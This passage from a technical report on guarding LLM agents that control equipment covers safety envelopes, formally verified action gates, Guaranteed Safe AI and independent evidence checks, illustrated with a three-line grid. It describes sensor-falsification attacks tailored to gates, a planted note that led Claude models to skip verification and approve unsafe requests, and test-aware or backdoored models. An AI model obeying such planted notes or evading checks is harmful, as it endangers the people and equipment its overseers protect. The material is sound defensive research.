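| Steps simulated | Successful missions | Times the fallback was used per drive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 16.8 |
| 2 | 54% | 15.4 |
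| 4 | 72% | 5.2 |
| 8 | 73% | 5.5 |

The one-step monitor intervened three times as often as the four-step monitor but was less effective, because it tended to act when the mission was already hard to save. The commands came from a rule-based planner rather than an LLM. In a smaller test with a neural network that had learned to drive by trial and error, the success rate rose from 28% to 75%.

### Learned envelopes

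An LLM agent often sees only a text description of the world, for which nobody has equations. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues trained a small Llama model, ReGuard, to estimate the envelope from its internal representation of such text. ReGuard learns a fallback at the same time by training in a simulator that reports how close each run came to failure.

ReGuard estimates the smallest margin that the system will have from now on if it does everything possible to stay safe:

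V(x) = the highest value, over all possible fallbacks, of (the smallest future margin)

A state is safe if V is zero or more. In the three-line example, the margin is 100 MW minus the load on the busiest line. With line A open and demand rising by 15 MW a minute, a fallback that starts at 170 MW lets the flow reach 190 MW. Each remaining line then carries 95 MW, so V is 5 MW. If the fallback starts at 200 MW, each remaining line reaches 110 MW, so V is −10 MW.

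Pandya and colleagues tested ReGuard on a simulated car that moves at a constant speed among obstacles. When ReGuard did all the steering, the car failed in 18.8% of drives, compared with 13.2% for a similar system that was given the exact positions. ReGuard also overestimated what its fallback could handle, flagging as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which the fallback would fail. A learned envelope like this one has no proof that it is safe.

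The approach can still catch mistakes that a one-step check would miss, even outside physical systems. In one shopping task, an agent had to bring a $470 cart below $50 by removing five of its seven items. An unprotected Llama agent had removed two of the cheapest items by its third step. It had two removals left but could no longer succeed, because the two cheapest remaining items cost $50.99 together. ReGuard and GPT-4o each met the budget from seven of eight starting carts, while the unprotected Llama agent met it from five.

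### Where no safe stop exists

Refusing an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. In the three-line grid, doing nothing is safe at the start, when all the lines are in service. Once A is open and demand is rising, the other lines will overload unless someone acts. TwinGridShield's default of sending no command would not help then, and the operator it alerts might not have time to respond.

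Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a guard that ended the simulation whenever it detected danger. This guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended runs before the crash, which a real car can't do. When they gave this guard a recovery policy to use instead of stopping, the share of drives that reached the goal barely improved, because the guard could recognise a crash only one step ahead, when it was often too late to steer away.

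A fallback that is too weak causes the same problem. In all 30 failed missions that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback activated but was not enough. Most failures happened in dense traffic, where slowing down and staying in lane may not prevent a collision. A better detector would have helped in the nine cases where the monitor reacted late or not at all, but the others needed a better fallback or an earlier refusal.

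*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a related risk in filters that adjust an action instead of switching to a fallback. Near the edge of the envelope, the equipment's limits may conflict with the safety rules, leaving no adjusted action that satisfies both.

For a grid agent, the decisive check therefore comes before line A opens, while the agent can still safely do nothing.

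### What an envelope costs

An envelope built for the worst case blocks many actions that would have turned out well. If demand can rise by 15 MW a minute but rarely does, the gate will block opening A at 190 MW on many days when nothing would have gone wrong. Jäger and colleagues describe the same problem in Simplex systems, where underestimating what the fallback can recover from makes the decision module take control too early.

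On drives without faults, Tsai and Hariri's monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. TwinGridShield blocked no safe commands in Rafy's tests, even with wrong data, but it also had no safety margin. If engineers guard against ratings that are 20% too high by entering 80 MW for each line, B and C are allowed to carry only 160 MW together. To allow for demand that rises by 15 MW a minute, the agent may open A only at 125 MW or less, so the maintenance might have to wait for a night with low demand.

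More accurate ratings and demand forecasts would allow smaller margins. A stronger fallback would too, because the system could wait longer before intervening. Auto GCAS, for example, acts only after a human pilot would have pulled up, which keeps it from interfering with normal flying. It can wait that long because its fallback is a quick, simple 5 g pull-up.

On the three-line grid, operators could pay a factory to switch off 20 MW of demand immediately on request. With the original 100 MW limits and demand rising by 15 MW a minute, the fallback would then work at demand up to 200 MW instead of 180 MW, and the agent could open line A at up to 185 MW instead of 165 MW.

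## Proving that the gate holds for any model output

An envelope protects the grid only if the gate that enforces it works on every tool call, including calls that nobody thought to test. Nobody can prove what a large language model will propose, but the gate is ordinary software, so engineers can try to prove that it sends only permitted commands whatever the model proposes.

### A procedure that may return anything

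Moon and Varshney call this containment verification. They use Dafny, the program verifier that also checks SOTERIA's plans. In Dafny, a programmer can declare a procedure without writing its body. The verifier then has only the procedure's return type to work with, so it must prove every later claim for all values of that type. Moon and Varshney declare the language model this way, as a procedure that takes the current state and returns a value of type `Action`.

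Suppose `Action` contains `open_line(A)`, `set_flow(x)` and `wait`. The verifier checks all three at every step, with every possible x. The model returns a value of this type whether it works correctly, makes mistakes or is under an attacker's control, so one proof covers all these cases.

The guarantee depends on keeping the list of actions narrow. If `Action` also includes a general command line, the gate can restrict who reaches it but has little control over what happens there. Moon and Varshney therefore want developers to give agents a few specific actions.

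### The proof for three lines

The proof needs a transition system, which consists of:

- a set of states and a starting state
- the actions the model may return
- the events the gate may emit, such as an order to a breaker
- a rule for which event and new state can follow each state and action

The rule must cover every combination of state and action. When the gate refuses an action, the event is "no effect".

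For the three-line grid, the state consists of the measured flow f, the ordered flow t, and whether line A is in service. To keep the example short, we assume that lines B and C stay in service and that only the agent's orders change the flow. A real proof would also need the margins for rising demand.

| Action | The gate sends it only if | New state |
|---|---|---|
| `set_flow(x)` | x is 0–300 MW with A in service, or 0–200 MW with A out | t becomes x |
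| `open_line(A)` | f and t are both at most 200 MW | A is out |
| `wait` | Always | f moves up to 10 MW closer to t |

The invariant is that f and t are at most 300 MW, and at most 200 MW if A is out. It implies that no line carries more than 100 MW, because three lines share at most 300 MW and two lines share at most 200 MW. The proof is by induction:

1. At the start, A is in service and f and t are both 240 MW, so the invariant holds.
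2. If the gate sends `set_flow(x)`, x is within the limit for the current state of A, so the invariant still holds.
3. If it sends `open_line(A)`, f and t are already low enough for two lines.
4. After `wait`, f lies between its old value and t, and both were within the limit.
5. If the gate refuses an action, nothing changes.

These cases cover every value the model can return, so the invariant holds after any number of steps.

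The condition on t is easy to leave out. Suppose the gate checks only the measured flow before opening A. An agent could cut the flow to 190 MW, wait five minutes, order 240 MW for the evening peak and open A immediately. The limit on `set_flow` allows the new order because A is still in service, and the contract for `open_line(A)` allows the opening because the flow is still 190 MW. Two minutes later the flow is 210 MW and each remaining line carries 105 MW. An attempted proof exposes the mistake at step 3, because A could be out while t is 240 MW.

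*Tether* (2026), a policy engine for agents, applies induction to a written policy in the same way. Its theorem establishes that seven safety invariants hold for every starting state and every finite sequence of actions that the policy allows. A language model writes the proof, and the proof-checking language Lean checks it.

### From the table to the program

The program that runs on the grid is more complicated than this table, since it also parses text, writes logs and handles errors. Moon and Varshney therefore use an abstract model, such as the table, and a detailed model of the program. Both are transition systems with the same actions. A relation R pairs states in one model with states in the other, and a relation Q does the same for events. For example, the program may store the flow as 190,000 kilowatts, which R pairs with 190 MW in the table.

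Each system has a policy, written as a condition on a single step. It can refer to the state before the step, the action, the event and the state afterwards. The program refines the abstract model if three conditions hold:

- **R1:** R pairs the two starting states.
- **R2:** Whenever the program takes a step from a paired state, the abstract model can take a step with the same action, after which R pairs the new states and Q pairs the events.
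- **R3:** If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the matching program step satisfies the program's policy.

The soundness theorem states that if the abstract model is safe for every sequence of actions and the program refines the model, then the program is also safe for every sequence.

For any run of the program, the proof builds an abstract run with the same actions. R1 pairs the starting states. R2 supplies an abstract step that matches the program's first step and leaves the states paired, so R2 applies again to the second step, and so on. Every step of the abstract run is safe by assumption, and R3 carries that safety over to the program, regardless of how the model chose its actions.

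R2 exposes hidden shortcuts in the code. The software that Sah and colleagues tested ran an agent's last proposal after three rejections in a row. A grid gate with that shortcut could open A at 240 MW, where the table allows only "no effect". No abstract step would match that action, so the proof would fail.

### PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building agents as graphs. Their policy lets the agent read files only inside a given folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take at most a set number of steps. Dafny proved that the loop carrying out the agent's actions follows these rules, then compiled the loop into Python.

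The theorem applies to the formal model of the loop, but no proof connects that model to the timing or concurrency of the running Python. Moon and Varshney therefore also tested the compiled program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and the program recorded only permitted events.

The researchers believe this is the first proof of its kind for an agent framework. The proof is small because the interface has only four kinds of action and the rules are simple. Extending it to a framework such as LangChain, which has dozens of actions, is future work. The grid gate in the table is closer in size to PocketFlow than to LangChain, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to verify such a gate.

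### A proof of nothing

Language models wrote most of the formal material for PocketFlow, including the specification. This is risky because a specification can be vacuous, meaning it is true whatever the program does. Suppose a specification requires every entry in a list of opened lines to have a flow of 200 MW or less. If the formal model never adds anything to the list, the requirement holds even for a gate that opens line A at 240 MW.

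A model that can see the code may also write a specification that merely describes it, bugs included. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney had the model derive the safety property without access to the implementation. Each specification and proof then had to pass three checks:

1. The Dafny code must parse and have consistent types.
2. The proof must fail when its invariant and its reasoning are removed.
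3. The proof must fail when a language model plants a plausible error in it.

They ran the process on two agents, once with the code hidden and once with it visible. One agent searched documents and could read only those on an approved list. The template for the safety property had fields only for files and tool calls, not for documents.

With the code hidden, the model treated reading a document as a tool call, so the rule "every tool call is on the approved list" restricted which documents the agent could read. With the code visible, the model distinguished documents from tools and left the list of tool calls empty. The empty list satisfied the rule, and nothing in the specification restricted the documents. This version passed all three checks, and Dafny accepted the proof.

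The checks missed the problem because they altered only the proof file, and the main part of the proof was genuine. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety rule applies to something that can happen. For the grid, the verifier would have to produce a permitted run in which A opens. This would also catch a gate that refuses everything. Engineers can also test the proof by deleting the flow check from the gate and confirming that the proof fails.

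### What the proof takes for granted

The proof still depends on a trusted base, and on parts of the system that the theorem leaves out:

| What has to be right | How it could fail on the three-line grid |
|---|---|
| The written policy | It limits line loads but has no rule about the maintenance crew |
| The match between modelled and real events | The command labelled "breaker A" opens breaker B |
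| The single route to the equipment | The agent can run code that connects to the breakers directly |
| The conversion of the model's output into an action | It passes on a flow of "not a number" |
| Dafny and its compiler | A bug accepts a false proof or changes the gate's logic |
| The operating system, hardware and timing | Two requests arrive at once, or a memory fault changes the stored flow |

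The fourth row describes a common trap. In Python, any size comparison with the special value "not a number" is false, so a check written as "refuse if x is above 200" would let that value through, even if the check had been proved correct for all ordinary numbers.

Proof tools can have bugs too. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Lean has had some, but a small core of code checks the proofs, and programmers have written versions of that core in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another, so checking a proof with two of them reduces the risk considerably.

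Moon and Varshney recommend adding a sandbox for effects that bypass the gate. A sandbox limits what the agent's process can reach, but sandboxes have weaknesses too. In April 2026, researchers disclosed a Linux kernel flaw that let a process gain extra privileges and had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade.

Permitted messages can also do harm through their content. If the agent may text the maintenance crew, a proof can show that it contacts only people on the crew list, but the message "line A is dead, start work" would pass the gate even if line A is live. Engineers could replace free text with a fixed notice that the gate sends only when a sensor shows that the breaker is open. The notice's accuracy would then depend on the sensor rather than the model. This works for a few routine messages but not for an explanation of why the maintenance is necessary.

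### Guaranteed Safe AI

Containment verification covers the commands that leave the gate. A more ambitious programme seeks guarantees about what happens in the world afterwards. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems from three components:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
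- a **safety specification**, which defines the acceptable effects
- a **verifier**, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

In the three-line example, the world model describes how lines share the flow and how fast generators ramp. The specification is the 100 MW limit, and the verifier checks the induction. The guarantee can be absolute or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

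A proof that the gate holds for every model output also covers the dangerous outputs that testing might miss. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and a model might behave well only because it recognises a test. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger.

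Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges. About 25% of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for using physical models but weaker evidence for formal proof, because bridge builders also relied on generous safety margins, inspections and lessons from collapses.

The most serious objection is that nobody can model the world well enough. The definition requires a world model that includes every future effect relevant to the specification. That is feasible for a breaker, whose effects on line loads follow known equations. But an agent that writes to hospital staff affects patients through what the staff do next, and nobody has equations for that. The specification is also difficult to write, because a rule against harming people needs formal definitions of harm and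 causation. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither is easy to formalise in general.

They suggest making the world model deliberately pessimistic, so that it includes everything that could really happen and more. For example, the grid model can allow demand to rise by 15 MW a minute even if it seldom rises that fast. A more pessimistic model is less useful, however. If it allowed demand to rise without limit, A would never be permitted to open. They also suggest using several world models, or a probability distribution over them.

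Doubt about the world model limits the guarantee, just as doubt about the experts' judgement limited their claim about an agent's failure rate. If engineers are 99% sure of the model, the chance of harm could be as high as 1% even with a perfect proof. To lower that figure, they need to measure and test the physical system.

In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car's test record may stop being valid if people start to drive more aggressively around such cars. A world model that assumed the old driving style would stop being valid for the same reason. Still, a written model has an advantage, because its assumptions are explicit and software can monitor them. If demand rises by 18 MW in a minute, the gate can detect that the proof no longer applies and stop approving new outages.

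Guaranteed Safe AI therefore looks realistic for a gate with a few physical commands. For a general assistant, it is still a research proposal.

### Do impossibility results rule this out?

Some critics argue that verification is incomplete in principle, so no AI system can have a real safety proof. They often cite Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing had proved unsolvable.

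Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but a proof about one particular program is still possible, such as the induction for the three-line gate. Engineers can also choose how to write the gate, so they can simplify the code until the verifier can handle it.

The theorem does matter if the agent submits whole programs for approval. No gate can decide correctly for every script whether the script would ever open A above 200 MW. A gate that never approves a dangerous script must also fail to approve some safe ones. This is another reason to have the agent submit individual commands, which the gate can check one at a time.

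Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes a newer argument. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy as one string x, and considers statements of this form:

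x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n

Hasan proves that for any sound formal system of sufficient power, no such statement is provable once n is large enough. Suppose one were provable. A program could then search through all proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and print the x mentioned in it. The program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the digits of n, so for large n it is much shorter than n. This gives x a description shorter than n, which contradicts the statement.

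The proof works, but the obstacle is entirely in the second half of the statement, that the case's complexity exceeds a given level. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that formal systems can't prove that particular strings have very high complexity. Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. That doesn't follow, because a verifier has to prove only the first half, that the case is compliant.

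A simple policy provides a counterexample to Hasan's argument. Suppose the input is a long, random meter log, the output is an ordered flow, and the policy is that the order must be at most 200 MW. As the argument assumes, these cases can be arbitrarily complex, and compliant cases are plentiful. Yet a verifier can certify every compliant case by comparing one number with 200. The verifier can't prove that the log is complex, but certification doesn't require that proof.

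Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output. This is sensible engineering, but it would not avoid the claimed limit, because if a compliant case had no proof, there would be none to attach.

Even if an incompleteness result of this kind were true, it would mean only that a verifier fails to certify some safe actions. A gate that refuses whatever it can't certify would block some useful actions but would not approve a dangerous one.

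### The falling cost of proofs

The effort required used to be a much better argument against proofs than incompleteness. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. Few companies would put that much work into a gate they expect to change every few months.

Language models have quickly changed this. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert as "project manager". More recently, *log who watches the watchers* describes how ten agents built and proved a version of the compression library zlib on their own. Moon and Varshney's process used 1.6–3.4 million tokens per run, and Dafny then checked each path through the agent's workflow in one to three seconds.

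Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project so far, in which Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company, and had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software.

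OSS-Fuzz feeds programs huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications that rule out crashes on any input up to a set size, not just the inputs tried. According to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report from РБК-Украина, the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library. That works out to about 750,000 lines of proof per entry point. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs.

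The work also uncovered bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude fixed bugs it found, then proved the fixed code correct.

These proofs apply only to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running on a mathematical model of Linux. They cover only the stated properties and inputs, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the libraries are free of bugs. For a grid gate, such a proof could show that the library that decodes meter readings never crashes with a memory error, but the library could still decode 240 MW as 190 MW.

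The checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, so a proof produced with little effort is as good as one that took a lot of work. Specifications have no such checker, as the empty list in the document-search agent showed. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, describes start-ups that hope to cut verification from years to hours or days. But someone still has to define how the software should behave, and designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use.

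For the three-line gate, engineers would have to review the table, the invariant and the links between the model and the equipment, which might take a few days. Changing the gate's code would require a new proof, though a language model could probably write most of it. Replacing the agent's model would not require a new proof, as long as the new model still acts only through the same gate and list of actions.

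## Checking that the gate's evidence is independent

Suppose engineers have proved that the gate never approves an overload. The flow is 190 MW, and the records list a limit of 100 MW for line B, but its true limit is 90 MW. The agent looks up the limit, predicts that opening line A would put 95 MW on each of lines B and C, and proposes opening it. The gate uses the same record, makes the same prediction and approves. Line B then carries 5 MW more than its true limit, even though the software behaves as proved.

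A gate can approve an unsafe action because its measurements or records are wrong, while the agent doesn't object because it relies on the same ones. Xia calls this a shared-evidence failure in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*. The evidence is part of the trusted base, but a proof about the gate's code doesn't check whether it is accurate.

Wrong limits are a problem in practice. NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, reports in *ERO Enterprise Themes and Best Practices for Sustaining Accurate Facility Ratings* (2022) that inaccurate ratings can go undetected for long periods. A line can carry only as much as its weakest component, so a crew that replaces one switch after a storm may lower the limit without anyone updating the database. A gate can't detect an outdated rating by calculating more carefully, which is why Rafy's TwinGridShield approved up to 30% of unsafe commands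 when its ratings were too high.

### Why a second checker may not help

Adding another checker helps only if the two checkers fail for different reasons. When one fault defeats several safeguards at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* describes an aircraft with three sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. Two of them stuck at similar values. The flight computer treated two similar values as correct, so it discarded the third sensor's reading, even though that sensor was the only one working. An automatic protection then pushed the nose down.

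Software versions written by different people also fail together. Some engineers had hoped to make programs reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. One of several explanations Knight and Leveson suggest is that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different programmers to the same mistake. For example, more than one programmer checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line.

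In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and found 429 joint failures, where 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131, but the worst groups failed 419 times because most of their members made the same mistake. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of code from twelve models, found that voting among five versions achieved only 44% of the improvement that independence would have given.

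Language models that answer questions have the same weakness. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so using a more accurate second model doesn't necessarily make the check more independent.

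A different model matters less than different evidence. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, simulated agents that restart jobs and change access rights in IT systems, often with out-of-date information. Two checks had to approve each proposal. The first always used a copy of the data that came from the same source as the agent's. The researchers varied the second:

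| Second check | Unsafe proposals approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% |
| Different model, same source | 62.9% |
| Same model, independent source | 33.3% |
| Different model, independent source | 22.9% |

Changing the source reduced unsafe approvals by about 41 percentage points, and changing the model reduced them by about 11. The independent source helped much less when it was also out of date. The model must also be able to use the source correctly. In a test on financial tables, one of two small models rejected every answer, and the other approved slightly more wrong answers with the correct independent table than with the corrupted one.

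Adding more checkers of the same kind eventually stops helping. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives a ceiling on how much a series of checkers can help when they all miss the same errors. Suppose 10 of 100 proposals are unsafe, and 2 of those 10 depend on a wrong line limit that every checker uses. Even if the checkers catch the other 8 and never reject a safe proposal, 92 proposals pass and 2 of them (2.2%) are unsafe, however many such checkers the team adds.

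Agreement can make matters worse by raising confidence. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, had language model agents write reports on the same document and then combined the reports as if each were new evidence. The resulting range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report but only 26% of the time with 32, because it had become far too narrow. Bara also proves that one can't in general tell from the text of the reports whether they share a source, so the system has to record where each piece of evidence came from.

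The same caution applies to evaluation. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), a monitor and a benchmark both flagged 161 runs, compared with the 93 expected if they were independent. This agreement reflected shared labels, so it was not independent confirmation.

### A test with a hidden true grid

Xia studied the problem on a simulated local grid with 123 connection points and 26 solar installations. Exporting more solar power raises the voltage nearby, which must stay within 5% of its nominal value. Each case involved a request to let some installations export more after the operator had limited their output.

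The experiment used two models of the grid. One served as the real grid, and only the evaluator could see its state. The other was the operator's digital twin, which estimated the grid's current state from records, a few grid sensors, demand forecasts and reports from the solar installations. The ordinary gate simulated each request on the twin and approved it if the predicted voltages were within the limit and the measurements passed standard tests for bad data.

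This gate worked well with honest data, approving 3% of unsafe requests and rejecting 3% of safe ones. Xia then let an attacker falsify the solar installations' reports in a way that the bad-data tests rarely noticed. In a separate set of cases, the reports were honest, but the records assigned a solar installation to the wrong phase. (Local grids deliver power on three sets of wires, called phases, and each has its own voltage.)

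The independent evidence came from customers' smart meters, which the attacker could not alter. The table compares the gates over 1,654 requests, all deliberately close to the voltage limit. The last column gives results for unaltered data and correct records.

| Gate | Unsafe approved, falsified reports | Unsafe approved, wrong phase | Safe rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 42% | 3% |
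| Ordinary gate with a 0.5% margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| Ordinary gate with a 1% margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Also rechecks the limit with new readings from the suspect source | 82% | 29% | 18% |
| Also compares four smart meters with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
| Also rechecks the limit with four smart meters | 3.2% | 28% | 21% |
| Also makes a small trial step | 94% | 21% | 3% |
| Smart-meter recheck and trial step | 3.1% | 12% | 22% |

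Xia proposes the gate in the last row. Its 3.1% rate comes from 147 unsafe requests, so the true rate under this attack could plausibly be between 1.3% and 7.3%. No approved request would have exceeded the limit by more than about 0.5%.

Every safe request in the test was within 1% of the limit, and most of the 22% that the meter check rejected were much closer than that. The check almost never rejects safe requests further from the limit. Using a larger margin instead would reject more safe requests and give worse protection, because an attacker who knows the margin can aim just inside it.

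### Three design rules

Xia draws three rules from the analysis and tests.

**Recheck the claim itself.** The claim is that the voltage will stay within the limit after the action, so the gate should calculate this from the independent reading:

independent reading + predicted change ≤ limit

Comparing the meter reading with the estimate is weaker than the direct recheck, because ordinary meter error can hide a small false shift that matters near the limit. The comparison approved 58% of unsafe requests, and the direct recheck approved 3.2%. Adding the meter readings to the estimate is also weaker, because it averages them with the false reports. When both methods were tuned to reject the same share of safe requests, the combined estimate approved 32% of unsafe requests and the direct recheck 8%. Giving the suspect source much less weight reduced the combined estimate's share to about 10%,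 but the operator would have to know in advance which source to distrust.

In the three-line example, suppose the meter for the total flow is stuck at 190 MW while 240 MW is flowing. Independent meters on lines A and B each read 80 MW. Opening A would move half of its load to B, so the recheck gives 80 + 40 = 120 MW on B, and the gate blocks the action.

**The suspect source shouldn't be able to influence what the gate reads or where it measures.** Xia's gate measures at the points where the action should raise the voltage most. When it instead measured at the points with the highest estimated voltage, false reports could keep it from measuring at the trouble spot, and unsafe approvals rose from 3.2% to 15%.

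The gate must also use independent measurements to predict the change. Suppose the true flow is 210 MW, so each line carries 70 MW, but the total-flow meter is stuck at 150 MW. The gate reads 70 MW from an independent meter on B but uses the stuck meter to calculate A's flow as 50 MW. It predicts 70 + 25 = 95 MW on B and approves, although B will carry 105 MW. An independent meter on A would have prevented the mistake.

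The gate tests the twin's predicted response by applying a quarter or half of the requested change and comparing the effect with the prediction. Any constant error in a meter cancels out because the gate compares only the change in readings. This trial step helps when the records describe the grid wrongly, but it adds almost nothing against falsified reports, because the twin's predicted response is still roughly right in that case.

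A breaker can't open a quarter of the way. Operators could instead open line A on a night when only 100 MW is flowing and confirm that B and C each go to 50 MW. That would show whether the lines share the flow as the model predicts, but neither this test nor a perfect flow meter would reveal that B's limit is 90 MW. The limit needs an independent check. NERC recommends having someone other than the person who maintains the ratings inspect the installed equipment, and suggests inspecting a fifth of it each year to cover everything in five years.

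### Innocent errors in the records

Among the innocent errors, wrong phase labels caused the most trouble. They make the twin predict the voltage rise on the wrong wires. The smart meters are independent of the solar reports, but they don't fully correct this error because their phase labels come from the same records. As a result, the recheck alone still approved 28% of unsafe requests, compared with 12% when the gate also made a trial step. Most of the remaining mistakes came after the smaller trial step, when the unexpected change in voltage was hard to distinguish from meter noise.

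The full method also reduced unsafe approvals from 24% to 10% when the records understated a branch's electrical resistance, and from 12% to 3% when an installation's automatic voltage control was off but the records showed it as on. The ordinary gate's bad-data tests already caught gross errors, such as a switch recorded in the wrong position. But in the switch cases that gate also rejected every safe request, and would keep doing so until somebody corrected the record.

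A trial step is a real action, so it has its own risk. Trials never pushed the grid over the limit when the records were right, but they did so in 0.1% of the phase-label tests. The check also takes time, because on-demand meter readings take minutes. Xia suggests reserving the check for requests with a small predicted margin.

### Attacks tailored to the gate

The attacks in the table targeted the ordinary gate. Xia then let the attacker know how each gate worked and choose the most effective attack against it. These tailored attacks got 87% of unsafe requests through the proposed gate, because it had taken part of its predicted change from the suspect reports.

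Xia closed this route by calculating the change from the operator's own commands. On a fresh set of cases, tailored attacks got 20% of unsafe requests through the repaired gate, compared with 78% through the gate that used the meter readings in its estimate. Of the requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, the repaired gate let through 1.7%.

The 3.1% figure is therefore not an upper limit on what a determined attacker can achieve, and neither is 20%, because this attacker searched only a fixed set of strategies. Xia designed the gate specifically to avoid shared evidence and still missed a shared input, which shows why a team should trace every input to the gate's calculation back to its source.

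### What Claude models did

In these gate tests, it made no difference who proposed the action. Xia next had three Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, make the decisions. Their tools included the estimate, the twin, the smart meters and a trial step, and each result was labelled with its source. A simple script that relied on the estimate carried out every unsafe request when the reports were false.

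The models were much more careful, using the independent meters in 89–100% of runs without instructions to do so. With falsified reports and no gate, none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests broke the voltage limit. Those requests came from only 29 grid cases, each repeated with two attacks and three models, so they are weaker evidence than 174 independent tests.

Misleading data easily weakened this caution. When the data included a note stating that verification wasn't required, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all in the wrong place, and Opus approved none. With wrong phase labels, Haiku caused four violations in 23 unsafe requests, Sonnet caused one and Opus caused none. When the prompt included the checking procedure, Haiku caused one violation, Sonnet four and Opus two, but these differences could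 easily be chance.

Xia then applied the independent-evidence gate to the decisions the models had made without the procedure, which reduced the number of violations from eight to one. The models were already cautious, releasing 68–76% of the requested solar power in safe cases with honest data, so the gate lowered that share by at most four percentage points.

Another trial gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate's check as a tool. In one version using it was optional, and in the other the grid accepted only approvals that had passed the check.

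| Proposer | Used the check when optional | Violations, optional | Violations, mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 93% of runs | 10 of 164 | 12 of 164 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 100% of runs | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 |
| Script that never checks | 0% of runs | 72 of 164 | 0 of 164 |

The small increases for the two models could be due to chance. Nearly all of the models' violations were requests that the check wrongly passed, mostly because of phase-label errors. The requirement prevented all of the script's violations, but only because the script never obtained an approval and so released no power.

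### Voluntary and enforced checks

Enforcing a check ensures that it runs but doesn't make it more accurate. In the earlier trial, the enforced gate removed most violations because it replaced the models' own checks, which they sometimes skipped or did badly. In the later trial, the models were already using the gate's check nearly every time, so requiring it could remove few violations. Reducing the violations that remained would take better evidence, such as an independent record of the phases.

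Enforcement is still necessary. Xia tested one family of models on one grid, and the tailored attackers never targeted the models' own checking habits. A less careful model may behave more like the script. In the IT study, Zheng and colleagues let two small models reconsider 192 of their own unsafe proposals after seeing independent evidence, and 70% of the results were still unsafe. An operator can't count on a model's checking habits to persist if the model is replaced or reads a misleading note. In Xia's trial, making the check mandatory reduced the two models' safe solar output by two to five percentage points, which is a small loss for protection against such changes.

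Yet many deployed agents rely on the model to follow instructions without checking that it does. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined how agent software constrains its calls to language models. For 67% of the constraints that apply to the prompt, the program includes an instruction to comply but never verifies that the model did. One financial agent's prompt calls for at most eight indicators with exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call. Code could easily enforce constraints like this. Calls that influenced important decisions were barely better protected than the others.

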